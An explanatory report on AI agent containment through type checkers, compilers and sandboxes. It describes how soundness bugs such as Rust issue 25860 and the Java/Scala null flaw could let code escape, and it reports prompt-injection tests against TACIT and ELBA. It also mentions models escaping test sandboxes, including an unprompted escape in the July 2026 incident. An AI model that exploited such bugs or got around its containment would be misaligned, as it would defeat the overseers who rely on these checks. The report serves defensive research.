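# Could a coding agent find and exploit bugs in its own type checker or sandbox?

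## What would it mean for an agent to break its own type checker or sandbox?

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs code over many steps to finish a task. It can do whatever its code can do, which may include deleting files or sending private data to a stranger. The cause may be a mistake, prompt injection (instructions someone has hidden in a document or web page that the agent reads), or a model whose training left it with aims its developers did not intend. Containment is the attempt to limit the damage, whatever the cause. Many people do without it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 coding agent users, fewer than 40% of whom ran their agents in a sandbox.

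A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the Java applet as the standard example. An applet is a small program that usually cannot reach the file system or the network. An escape happens when code inside a sandbox reads or affects something that the designers meant to keep out of the code's reach.

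A sandbox confines code while it runs. A type checker, which is part of a compiler or proof tool, accepts or rejects a program by fixed rules before the program runs, and a developer can contain an agent by running only the code that passes. The software company VirtusLab compares the two approaches and recommends using both. In this report, "language-level containment" means containment enforced by a language's type checker, compiler or runtime rather than by the operating system or the hardware.

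### A toy example

Suppose a company offers a calculator as a public web service. When a visitor types a question, an agent writes a short program to answer it, and the service runs the program and displays the result. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use such a calculator to explain ELBA, their system for embedding agents in the programming language Haskell. The service accepts only programs of type `Int`, the type of whole numbers.

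In Haskell, this requirement excludes side effects as well as text and dates. A side effect is an operation that interacts with the outside world, such as reading a file or starting another program, and code without side effects is called pure. Each such operation has `IO` in its type, and so does any program that performs one. If a visitor asks the calculator to delete the server's files and then work out the factorial of 5, and the model writes that program, the checker rejects it for having the wrong type, so it never runs.

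All of this depends on soundness, which means that any program the checker accepts has the guarantee the checker promises. Under the definition for types in *Safety and Soundness*, a Brown University textbook chapter, if the checker assigns an expression the type *t*, and running the expression produces a value *v*, then *v* also has type *t*. The usual proof has two parts, progress and preservation. Progress means a program that passes the checker can always take another step of execution unless it has finished. Preservation means the step leaves the program's type unchanged. A well-typed program may still run forever, stop with one of a published list of errors, or return a wrong answer, such as 119 for the factorial of 5.

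Now suppose the checker has a soundness bug, a flaw in its rules or code that makes it accept something it should reject, and a program of type `Int` deletes files. The company loses the files and the basis for several design decisions. Its developers saw `Int` and had no reason to run the program in a separate process or keep passwords out of its reach. They may have let the service compute an answer once and reuse it, because GHC's *Safe Haskell*, a chapter in the manual of the main Haskell compiler, guarantees that a pure function gives the same result every time and causes no side effects. These decisions were sensible if the type was correct, but nothing in the calling code checks it again.

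The manual gives a related example of an application that accepts plugins from strangers but lets them use only file operations that first test whether the path is permitted. A plugin that could perform an ordinary file operation under a pure type would bypass the test. Ordinary Haskell has a documented function, intended for experts, that makes this possible. Safe Haskell, a restricted form of the language, forbids that function, but a soundness bug could let a plugin do the same thing without it.

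### From the compiler to the virtual machine

The type checker is only the first stage that the calculator program passes. Few deployments use every stage below, but the order is typical.

The compiler then translates the accepted program into machine code. (ELBA instead uses an interpreter, which executes the program more directly.) The compiler is supposed to preserve the program's meaning, so it adds no new restrictions, but it can undo the checker's work. In a miscompilation, it turns a correct program into machine code that does something else, so a program whose source code is harmless may overwrite memory that it should never touch.

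The compiler is also a large program that reads text from an untrusted author. The security policy of GCC, the GNU compiler collection, warns that compiling untrusted source can lead to arbitrary code execution inside the compiler, and advises compiling such code in a sandbox. The policy of LLVM, another widely used compiler project, excludes many of its tools from any claim to withstand malicious input. GHC's documentation gives a similar warning about Safe Haskell, because certain compiler options can launch other processes during compilation. Compiling the calculator program can therefore cause harm before the program runs.

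Once the program starts, the language runtime manages its memory and makes the checks that nobody can make in advance, such as whether a position lies within a list or whether a file path really ends inside the permitted folder. Some runtimes are also sandboxes. A module in WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, can do no input or output by default. VirtusLab explains that an ability the host has not exposed does not exist for the module. But a runtime often shares a process with the application around it, so a flaw in the runtime can let the calculator program do anything the application is allowed to do.

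An operating-system sandbox confines the whole process, whatever language the program is written in. Linux containers and Apple's Seatbelt both work this way. Even if the type checker, compiler and runtime all failed, the sandbox would still protect any file its settings block the process from accessing. But its controls are coarse. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rule that data from customer A must never go to customer B. A type system can express that rule, but a sandbox that grants access to both customers' folders cannot.

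Its other weakness is the operating-system kernel, which controls the hardware and is shared by all containers on a machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out in its advice on running agents that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) cite a recent example called Copy Fail, a flaw that let a program raise its own privileges and had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade.

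A virtual machine addresses this weakness by giving the contained code its own operating-system kernel. Prasakis writes that an agent would have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the guest system, to reach the host. Cloud providers rely on the same arrangement for customers' untrusted code. It protects the host but doesn't by itself protect anything the user places inside. If a user shares a project folder with the virtual machine and also allows it internet access, the code can send the folder away without breaking the machine's isolation. Prasakis therefore treats the boundary with the host and the boundary with the network as separate problems.

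A guarantee's trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It differs from one guarantee to another, even on the same machine. If the calculator program runs inside a strict container, a soundness bug alone does not defeat the guarantee that it changes no files, because a program that escapes its language-level containment is still in the container. The container cannot enforce the rule about customers A and B, because only the language level can express it. That rule therefore depends on the checker, the compiler, the runtime and the libraries they trust all being correct.

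### Breaking a barrier and going around it

Code can get past a barrier that works as its designers intended, as well as one that is broken. Zhou and colleagues describe a weakness of each kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can match shell commands against lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. In March 2026, a faulty update caused it to compare only the first part of a compound command with the forbidden list, so the rest went through unchecked. Correcting the matching code would fix this. The other weakness exists even when the matching works correctly. If the rules permit a command that starts a language interpreter, the interpreter can open a file that the rules forbid, because the matcher checks only the command, not what the interpreter does next.

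Typed systems have the same gap. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, present TACIT, which runs an agent's code only if it compiles in a restricted form of the language Scala. They acknowledge that an external command started from that code leaves the typed boundary, and that protection then depends entirely on the list of permitted commands. They also exclude timing leaks, in which a program with access to a secret could reveal one bit of it by running longer or shorter, without doing anything its type forbids.

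Moon and Varshney state this point as an explicit assumption, effect exclusivity: every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface they verified. Their proof covers every action that an AI, however capable, could send through that interface, but not effects that occur by another path, such as a bug in the Python runtime or the hardware.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs, since fixing a soundness bug in the type checker won't shorten an overly permissive list of commands, or vice versa. Some cases are mixed, as when a sandbox permits contact with a service that has a flaw of its own. If the agent exploits that flaw to defeat the designers' purpose, it has escaped by going around the sandbox. It broke the service, but the sandbox's rules held.

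### Finding, exploiting and choosing to exploit

An exploit is an input that uses a bug to gain an effect the system was meant to prevent, and many bugs never yield one. A type checker that crashes on odd input has failed, for example, but it has not accepted the program. Even a soundness bug may not give an agent anything useful. In a proof checker, the clearest sign of a soundness bug is an accepted proof of False, a contradiction from which any statement follows. Such a proof means the checker's results can no longer be trusted, but it doesn't give the agent access to any files. GCC's policy makes a similar distinction for its runtime libraries, where whether a bug counts as a security bug often depends on how an application uses the library and whether an outsider could supply the data that triggers the bug.

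Writing an exploit on request is again different from deciding to use one. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic's testers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a restricted environment, and the model developed an exploit that got it onto the internet. Because the testers had asked for the escape, this is good evidence of the model's ability but poor evidence about what it would do with an ordinary programming task.

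Models have also escaped isolation without human direction, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the July 2026 incident it describes, models under evaluation got out through a service that the sandbox allowed them to reach. This is evidence about whether agents will get past a barrier without instructions to do so, but it doesn't show that the same agents could find a soundness bug in a type checker, which is a different target and may require different skills.

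We also can't tell from a clean record why an agent has never attacked its checker. It may lack the ability, have had no occasion to try, or have been trained not to try.

### The agent as author of the checker's input

A contained coding agent supplies the program itself, whereas in most computer security the attacker supplies data to a program that someone else wrote. The checker's input is whatever the agent chooses to write in a general-purpose programming language, and the checker must handle all of it correctly.

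Many compilers were not built to withstand an author who is trying to break them. Under GCC's policy, a flaw in the compiler itself is a potential security issue only if it produces vulnerable output from correct source code that the user already trusts. An ordinary programmer who stumbles on a soundness bug will usually rewrite the offending line, because they want a working program. Safe Haskell and TACIT are exceptions. Safe Haskell was designed with untrusted code in mind from the start, and TACIT's designers assume that the model behind the agent may be a fully cooperating attacker.

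Lean is a programming language and proof checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and then rechecks it outside, where the author's code can't interfere. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel (the small core that implements this logic and decides whether a proof is valid), the tool's own code and the sandbox, and must have stated the theorem correctly.

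An agent usually gets more than one attempt. When a program fails the type check in ELBA, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again. Developers include this loop to help an honest agent finish its work, but it would also help a hostile one, since every rejection reveals something about where the rules apply.

The agent does not control everything. In ELBA, the surrounding program fixes the type that the agent's code must have, and the developer chooses which functions the code may call. Scala's safe mode, which TACIT uses, has an annotation that marks library code as trusted, and VirtusLab notes that code written in safe mode cannot apply it to itself. But the agent still writes the program, and to exploit a soundness bug in the checker, it needs to write one that the checker wrongly accepts.

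## How can a type checker contain an agent, and what must be trusted?

The calculator was easy to contain because it didn't need access to the outside world, but most coding agents do. An agent that compares contracts has to read them, and an agent that fixes a bug has to edit files, so a type that forbids every side effect would make both useless. Containing them requires types that permit some effects and forbid others. TACIT does this in Scala and ELBA does it in Haskell, and their designers have tested both against attacks.

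### How TACIT runs an agent's code

TACIT comes from EPFL, the Swiss university where Martin Odersky's group develops Scala. It is a server that existing agents, such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, can use as a tool. The agent sends Scala code to the server, which passes it to the Scala compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the server returns the error message without running the code. Otherwise, the server runs the code in an interactive Scala session and returns the output.

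Code that the compiler accepts can reach files, other programs and the network only through a small library that comes with the server. This contains the agent only if it has no other tools. Claude Code, for example, has its own tools for running shell commands and editing files, and TACIT's compiler doesn't check what the agent does with them. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, therefore recommends disabling those tools.

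The library grants access through capabilities, which are unforgeable program values. Code can't use a resource unless it holds a capability for it. To work in a folder, the agent's code calls a library function with the folder's name and a block of code. The function creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block, and cancels it when the block finishes. While the block runs, the library rejects any path outside the folder. Access to commands and websites works the same way, with a list of permitted names for each.

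Older capability languages enforced such rules only while the program ran. Scala's capture checking also records capabilities in types, so the compiler can determine before the program starts which capabilities a piece of code might use. Suppose `f` is a capability for one file. A function that takes text and writes it to that file has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns no useful value. The braces hold the function's capture set, which is the set of capabilities it may use. A function with the same input and output types that uses no capabilities has the type `String -> Unit`, with an empty capture set.

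In the simplest case, the compiler compares the set of capabilities a function captures with the set its context allows. If the context allows `f` and `g`, the compiler accepts a function that captures `f` or nothing. If the context allows no capabilities, the compiler accepts only pure functions. The same comparison stops a capability from outliving its block. In one program from the TACIT tests, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block so that it could use them later. The compiler rejected the program because each handle's type included the block's capability, which the result's type could not include.

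Capture checking alone would not hold a hostile author, because Scala has features that override its type system. A type cast, for instance, tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, so it could erase a capability from the type while the value still held it. Safe mode, an experimental subset of the language, removes these features. Scala's *Safe Mode*, a page in the language's reference documentation, lists the restrictions:

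- no unchecked casts or pattern matches
- no features from a module that Scala reserves for unsafe operations
- no annotations that switch off checks
- no runtime reflection, which lets a running program inspect and manipulate its own objects
- capture checking always on, including for changes to stored data
- no use of global objects unless they are themselves safe

Scala 3.8.3 introduced safe mode, which Mazur describes in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* as meant for code from agents or other untrusted authors.

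### Keeping a secret from the agent that processes it

Odersky and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that must compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The agent's model runs in someone else's cloud, so the contracts' text must never reach it. An access list can't express this requirement, because the agent has to open the files to compare them.

TACIT uses a wrapper type called `Classified`. When the agent's code reads a contract, it receives a `Classified[String]`, a sealed container with text inside. The code can store the container and pass it around, but lacks the capability needed to open it. It can still pass a function to the container's `map` operation, which applies the function to the hidden text and seals the result in a new container.

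`map` protects the data by accepting only functions of type `T -> U`, which have an empty capture set. A function that counts the words in a contract is pure, so the compiler accepts it, and the agent gets a sealed number. A function that writes the contract to a file `f` captures `f`, so the compiler rejects the whole program before any of it runs. During the tests, one agent read a GitHub access key and tried to print it from inside `map`. The compiler rejected the program because printing requires an input/output capability.

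The compiler would also reject a function that printed only the word "done", because it doesn't determine whether a function reveals the secret. This makes the rule simple enough to check reliably, but it rules out some harmless programs.

If a task requires a model to read the text, the agent's code can send the container to a second, local model that the user trusts, and the reply comes back sealed. If the code prints a container, the agent sees `Classified(****)` and the user sees the contents on a separate channel. The contents stay sealed in later turns too.

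### How TACIT performed in tests

Odersky's group built its main safety test around a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, such as summarising a classified incident report, and paired each with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. The simpler injections were instructions in developer notes or code comments. Some of the more advanced ones supplied ready-made Scala code that read the secret files. In 11 further trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked for the secrets outright in five of these and used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency, in the other six.

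Each model therefore faced 131 trials with the `Classified` wrapper and the same 131 with the secrets as ordinary text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output. With the wrapper, both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were secure in every trial. Without it, Sonnet was secure in 98.5% of trials and leaked secrets in response to two of the pretexts. MiniMax was secure in 91.6% and leaked secrets in three injection trials and in 8 of the 11 trials with a malicious user.

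Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without help from the type system, so for that model only two trials separate the two conditions. The MiniMax results are better evidence that the wrapper has an effect, because it prevented 11 leaks there. The agents could also still do their work with the wrapper. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low score without the wrapper is partly an artefact, since the model often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

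The group also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection attacks, with other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. Across 963 injection trials for each model, in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel settings, one attack counted as a success. A user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a rival hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo scored this as a successful attack because the answer contained the rival's name. The researchers argue that this is a flaw in the scoring, because their policy lets public reviews reach the user. That seems right, since the agent did what the user had asked.

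The effect on performance varied by benchmark. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models did slightly better when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. These results show that current models can write the language, even though they had few examples of capture checking to learn from. They are weak evidence of how a strict policy would affect performance, because the customer service tools returned ordinary, unsealed data.

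On AgentDojo, where TACIT did seal data, the two models completed between 40% and 69% of tasks on average, depending on the setting. The researchers call this comparable to CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks untrusted data while a program runs. But the two systems differed widely on some groups of tasks, in both directions. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%, while with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

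### ELBA and language-based agent control

Zhou and colleagues call their general approach language-based agent control. The developer writes the whole application, including the code that surrounds the agent, in a pure, typed language and expresses each policy as a type. Haskell's types already separate pure code from code with side effects, so ELBA needs no equivalent of capture checking.

The calculator's type permitted no effects. To permit only certain effects, the developer defines a new effect type. In one of the paper's examples, an agent compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines an effect type `BibIO` with three operations: search the database, fetch an entry, and append an entry to a file. The fetch operation returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the append operation accepts only values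 of that type. The library hides the means of constructing such a value, so the agent's code can get one only by fetching an entry.

The agent's program must then have the type `BibIO ()`. It can sort and filter entries however it likes, but if it calls Haskell's ordinary function for writing files, it acquires the type `IO` and the checker rejects it. On 100 computer science topics, this agent wrote 925 citations without an incorrect author, year or identifier. A conventional agent with a web search tool made such errors in 19 of 1,002 citations.

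Zhou's group relies on Safe Haskell to exclude Haskell's own features for overriding the type system. A developer turns it on with a compiler flag. It plays the same role in ELBA as safe mode does in TACIT, but it is much older, and a research paper on it appeared in 2012.

ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, to enforce rules about where data may flow. LIO labels data with who may see it and which sources have influenced it. A running program also has a current label, which changes as the program reads data. Once the program has read a page from an untrusted website, it can no longer write to a destination that requires more trustworthy data. The type checker ensures that the agent's code goes through LIO, but LIO itself checks each flow at run time and raises an error if the flow isn't allowed.

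The researchers tested this arrangement on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models. Every model resisted all of the benchmark's own attacks even without policies, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies helped. The researchers simulated a worst case instead. In ELBA, an agent reads outside data by handing it to a subagent along with a task. The researchers changed the code so that whenever the data contained an injection, the subagent received only the data, without a task, and so followed the attacker's instructions. They ran each of the 105 combinations of user task and attack seven times, for 735 trials per model.

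| Model | Successful attacks, no policies | Successful attacks, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 (42%) | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 (37%) | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 114 (16%) | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 (27%) | 0 | 494 | 294 |

With policies on, ELBA resisted all 735 injections for every model. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had flagged 29 runs across the whole experiment because an agent opened a particular web address, an action the policies allow. The researchers reviewed each run by hand and found no violation.

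The policies also blocked much legitimate work, reducing the number of completed tasks by between a third and 44%, depending on the model. Even without an attack, the models completed only 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies, compared with 14 to 18 without them. CaMeL did worse under its own policies, completing 4 to 6. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a strict system can still be useful as a filter that approves the actions it can prove safe and leaves the rest for a person to decide.

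### What the guarantees depend on

Neither system requires trusting the model. ELBA includes a proof that treats the model as an arbitrary function, which could return any program.

The proof concerns a host language *L*, such as Haskell. A program's traces are the sequences of externally visible tool calls that it can make. The type system of *L* enforces a property *P* for the type *t* if, for every program *e* in *L*,

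*e* has type *t* ⟹ *P*(traces(*e*)).

For the bibliography agent, *P* might be that every entry written to the file came from DBLP. The theorem is that any property the type system enforces for ordinary programs in *L* also holds for programs that contain agent calls. To prove it, Zhou and colleagues replace each agent call with an ordinary function in *L* that queries the model, type-checks its reply and evaluates it. The reply may contain more agent calls, so they use induction on how deeply the calls can nest. The resulting program in *L* has the same type and traces as the original. *P* holds for the new program and therefore for the original.

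The theorem applies to a model of any ability and intent, but it assumes that *L* enforces *P*. If a soundness bug lets the compiler accept a program of type *t* that violates *P*, that assumption is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same dependence in *LACUNA*, which describes a later system from the TACIT group. In this system, the model's code becomes part of the program that runs the agent and can decide when to loop or start subagents. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole, so if the model writes code that deducts 50 from a balance of 100 and then makes a type error, the balance stays at 100. The researchers add no safety check of their own and state that the guarantee comes from the host compiler's soundness. The parts they trust include the type checker, the code generator, the runtime and the surrounding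 program.

TACIT's trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the runtime and, if the user has one, the local model.

The library has to use features that safe mode forbids, because it could not open a file without them. Its programmers mark such code with the trust annotation `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then assumes the code is safe. Scala's documentation gives the example of a cache that stores results in a variable the capture checker doesn't track. The cache is harmless if it holds only the results of pure functions, but the programmer has to verify that. According to Odersky and colleagues, the reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines, which is short enough for a careful review. The agent can also use those parts of Scala's much larger standard library that the compiler's developers list as assumed safe.

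A pure function inside `map` could raise an exception, a signal that something has gone wrong, with the secret text in its error message. Safe mode doesn't prevent this, because so many ordinary operations, such as dividing by zero, can raise exceptions that tracking them all in types would be impractical. The runtime has to catch the exception and keep its contents sealed. The local model also must not carry text from one request to the next, and no type can guarantee that either.

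The compiler is the component that requires the most trust. Capture checking has a better theoretical foundation than most language features because its base type system has computer-checked soundness proofs. Safe mode does not yet have the same support, and Odersky's group writes that a further argument would be needed to show that it provides the properties TACIT relies on. Even a complete proof would apply to a mathematical description of the language, not to the compiler code that checks an agent's program.

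That code is new and still changing. Scala's documentation for version 3.7.2 called capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". In *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a thread on the Scala users' forum, a programmer reported that the checker had accepted code that leaked a capability. A reply confirmed the flaw and added that the checker would even have accepted the function as pure, the property that `Classified` depends on. Odersky wrote a fix. The programmer had found the problem during ordinary work and apologised for finding so many unusual cases.

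According to lampepfl, as of March 2026 an early release of TACIT used a separate program to search the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and the developers planned to switch to the compiler's official safe mode later. Like Claude Code's command lists, a pattern search is a weaker safeguard, because its patterns have to cover every way of writing a forbidden operation.

### Attacks on the compiler itself

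None of the experiments in the TACIT paper had a model look for a program that the compiler wrongly accepts. The attackers in the 131 trials wanted secrets, and the agents that obeyed them tried obvious methods, such as reading a file and printing it. The score of 100% shows that the compiler reliably rejects obvious leaks, but not how hard it would be to find a soundness bug in capture checking or safe mode.

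ELBA's 735 out of 735 has the same limit. The simulated subagents followed the attacker's instructions, but these came from a general benchmark of Slack tasks and did not target Haskell's type checker. The researchers treat the result as deterministic and report no margin of error. This is reasonable if the compiler and LIO are sound, but the experiment assumed that they were.

People have used frontier AI models to look for exploits against TACIT in a set of hacking exercises, according to *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026), the abstract of an October conference talk. The abstract also presents CapybaraClaw, a permanent agent that EPFL and VirtusLab are building on TACIT. It doesn't give the results of the exercises, which would be more informative about a capable attacker than either paper's perfect score.

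### Adding an operating-system sandbox

Both groups see operating-system sandboxes as a complement to their work. Odersky and colleagues recommend one for any deployment where security is critical. They would use the sandbox to guard against escapes from the runtime, for example through a bug in the Java virtual machine that executes Scala programs, and TACIT to prevent leaks between operations that the sandbox has to permit.

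After a soundness bug, though, the sandbox could not keep the contracts secret, just as a container could not enforce the rule about customers A and B. The sandbox must let TACIT return its results to the agent, which passes them on to the model in the cloud. If the compiler had wrongly accepted a function that wrote the text of the contracts into those results, the sandbox would let the text through.

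## How do type checkers and compilers come to accept what they should reject?

The leak that a Scala programmer found in capture checking is an example of a common failure, in which a checker accepts a program whose type hides what the program can do. There are four main causes. The language's rules can be unsound, so even a compiler that follows them exactly accepts bad programs. The compiler can also implement sound rules incorrectly. Designers sometimes leave ways around the rules on purpose. Finally, a later stage of the compiler can mistranslate a program that passed a correct check.

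The cause affects how easily developers can fix the failure. They may be able to correct a bug in the compiler's code by changing a few lines, but correcting a flaw in the rules can break programs that people already use.

### Unsound rules in Java and Scala

*Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) presented short programs that convert a value of any type to any other type without a cast. The specifications of both languages had allowed this since 2004, when Scala had its first public release and Java gained generics, which let a programmer write, for example, one list type that works for numbers, text or anything else.

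The flaw concerns types that act as evidence. Suppose objects of a certain class can exist only if every A is also a B, as every integer is also a number. If a program holds such an object, the compiler can infer that every A is a B and let the program use an A wherever it needs a B. This inference is sound if the object exists. But both languages have null, a special value that means "no object" and can be used in place of any object. If a program supplies null instead of the evidence, the compiler draws the same conclusion even when it is false, such as when A is the type of integers and B is the type of text.

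Researchers had studied Java's type system closely during those 12 years and had proved several models of it sound. The full language was too large to formalise, so they used small models that kept only the features of interest. One of the most influential, Featherweight Java, left out null. This was harmless in the original model, which would have been sound even with null. Later researchers extended the model with types that rely on evidence, but none of them put null back, so their soundness proofs did not cover Java, which has null. Amin and Tate argue that computer-checked proofs would not have prevented the mistake, since the computer would have checked the same incomplete model.

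Someone reported the Scala flaw in 2008, but the developers deferred it and nobody recognised its wider significance. Amin and Tate found their examples by taking a soundness proof for a small model of Scala and looking for a step that would fail if the language had null.

The compilers did not follow the specification exactly. One example program passed the standard Java compiler of the time but not the Eclipse compiler or an early build of the Java 9 compiler. Those two happened to reject it because they considered the same constraints in a different order. They accepted another program with the same flaw, so a compiler that rejects a known example may still have the bug.

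Features that are each sound separately have clashed in other languages too. The designers of ML, a language from the 1970s, noticed early that combining generics with changeable data was dangerous, but the modern solution took a decade. Capture checking also has to work with the rest of Scala, and the leak on the Scala forum appeared where it interacts with varargs, which let a function take any number of arguments.

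### Why the Java runtime limited the harm

Amin and Tate's programs compile, but they fail when they run. The Java virtual machine (JVM), which also runs Scala programs, doesn't support generics directly. The compiler discards the generic types and inserts casts where the program depends on them, and the JVM checks every cast. If a value should be text but is a number, the JVM raises an exception. Without that check, the program might read memory for a field that the number doesn't have. Amin and Tate acknowledge that the flaw might still cause problems indirectly.

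The Scala team found related flaws that did not need null. It had no principled way to fix them all, so it postponed the fix and relied on the JVM to catch such cases.

The JVM's checks would be much less useful against a flaw in capture checking, because capture sets exist only during compilation. When the program runs, a cast cannot distinguish a function that writes to a file from one that uses no capabilities. If the compiler wrongly accepts a function as pure, TACIT's `map` operation will run it on the secret text without any error.

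Haskell also had a serious flaw, described in a 2007 bug report. A feature that generates code automatically clashed with functions that compute types, which let a program convert between unrelated types. GHC also discards types during compilation, but it doesn't add casts for a runtime to check, so nothing would have stopped the program when it ran. Safe Haskell's designers excluded the code-generating feature from their restricted language, and GHC's developers repaired the underlying rules in 2014.

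### Errors in the compiler, and a Rust bug from 2015

Even if a language's typing rules are sound, its compiler can implement them incorrectly. *Well-Typed Programs Can Go Wrong* (Chaliasos, Sotiropoulos et al., 2021) describes such a bug in the Java compiler. While working out which arguments a method would accept, the compiler replaced an unknown type with `Object`, the most general type in Java. It then let a program pass an array of strings to a method that required an array of integers. Java's rules forbid this, and the program stopped with a cast error when it ran.

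Rust's design is meant to ensure that ordinary code, called safe Rust, cannot corrupt memory. To do this, the compiler tracks how long the data behind each reference will exist. Rust's best-known soundness bug, issue 25860 in the project's bug tracker, dates from May 2015 and involves a gap in that tracking. The compiler assumes something about how long certain references last, and sometimes keeps that assumption after losing the condition that justified it. A program can then use a reference to data that no longer exists.

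This is an implementation error in that nobody intended safe Rust to allow it. But the relevant part of the type system has no full formal specification, so there is no clear line between a wrong rule and a wrong implementation. The Rust Project plans to write such a specification as a later step of *Project Zero*, its plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system.

The consequences are more serious than in Java because no virtual machine rechecks the types after the Rust compiler accepts a program. RustSec's *cve-rs introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust* (2025) is a security notice about a joke package that uses issue 25860 to reproduce classic memory errors, such as buffer overflows, entirely in safe Rust. In a buffer overflow, a program reads or writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. An attacker who controls such an error can often take over the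 whole process.

A partial fix covers some forms of the bug but leaves the underlying problem. According to the Rust Project, simple repairs would also make the compiler reject safe code that people already write. To tell safe code from unsafe code, the compiler has to track conditions that its old design couldn't represent where they were needed.

Much of this work depends on replacing the trait solver. A trait is a set of functions that many types can implement, and the solver determines which implementation a program should use. In *Rust's next-generation trait solver*, Alden (2026) traces the effort to 2015, when developers began a separate project to express Rust's type rules in formal logic. They later decided it didn't suit the compiler, partly because its error messages were worse, and in 2023 they started rewriting the solver inside the compiler.

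In August 2026, the team turned on the new solver by default in Rust's nightly test builds. *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 2026) calls it the largest single change to the compiler since Rust's first release. The solver was already known to fix more than 200 reported issues, but not 25860. The developers planned to make it standard within months, and removing the old solver would then let them fix the remaining soundness bugs. According to *Project Zero*, the check that should close most of the bugs related to 25860 is planned for some time after 2026.

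The Rust Project describes its open soundness bugs as obscure and says they have rarely, if ever, affected production systems. That record comes mostly from programmers who were not trying to get around the compiler's checks. The project still expects one of the bugs to become the basis of an exploit if they remain unfixed.

### Deliberate exceptions and TypeScript

Some programs need to do things that a type checker cannot verify. Rust has `unsafe` blocks for this, in which the programmer takes over responsibility for some of the compiler's guarantees. Safe Haskell and Scala's safe mode forbid similar escape hatches, such as unchecked casts. These escape hatches are not bugs, and a reviewer can search for them.

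TypeScript is Microsoft's typed version of JavaScript. Its designers aim to balance correctness and productivity, and they list a sound type system as a non-goal. A programmer can give a value the type `any`, which turns off most checks on it, or assert that a value has some other type.

TypeScript also accepts unsound code with no such marker. A program may pass a list of cats to a function that expects a list of animals, and the function may put a dog in it. The rest of the program still treats everything in the list as a cat. Java's designers made the same choice for arrays, but the JVM checks each value as the program stores it and would reject the dog. The TypeScript compiler removes types when it produces JavaScript, so there is no similar check when the program runs.

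This design suits programmers who want help finding mistakes in existing JavaScript. It also means that TypeScript's types cannot contain a hostile agent, even if the compiler has no bugs. A developer who lets an agent write TypeScript needs the JavaScript engine or a sandbox outside it to contain the agent.

### Correct programs that become wrong machine code

Rust uses LLVM to produce machine code, and a 2015 bug report described how LLVM mishandled endless loops in Rust programs. C++ allows a compiler to assume that a loop with no visible effects will eventually finish. LLVM made this assumption for every language it compiled, but Rust allows such a loop to run forever. LLVM could therefore take source code that the type checker had correctly accepted, remove the loop, and produce a program that crashed or ran code it should never have reached.

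This had to be fixed in LLVM, not in Rust's type rules. LLVM's developers changed how it treats loops, and the fix reached Rust in 2021. In an engine such as Wasmtime, which compiles untrusted WebAssembly modules, a miscompilation can break the sandbox.

### How often do compilers accept bad programs?

When Chaliasos and colleagues began their 2021 study, most research on testing compilers concerned crashes and miscompilations rather than type checking. They collected 4,153 fixed bugs related to types in the compilers for Java, Scala, Kotlin and Groovy, four languages that run on the JVM. They examined 320 of these by hand, 80 chosen at random for each language.

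In a follow-up, *Finding Typing Compiler Bugs*, Chaliasos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2022) looked for new bugs with a tool called Hephaestus, which generates random programs designed to be correct. A compiler that rejects one probably has a bug. To find soundness bugs, the tool replaces one type in a correct program with an incompatible type and checks whether the compiler still accepts the result. In nine months of testing the Java, Kotlin and Groovy compilers, the researchers found 156 bugs, of which developers confirmed 137.

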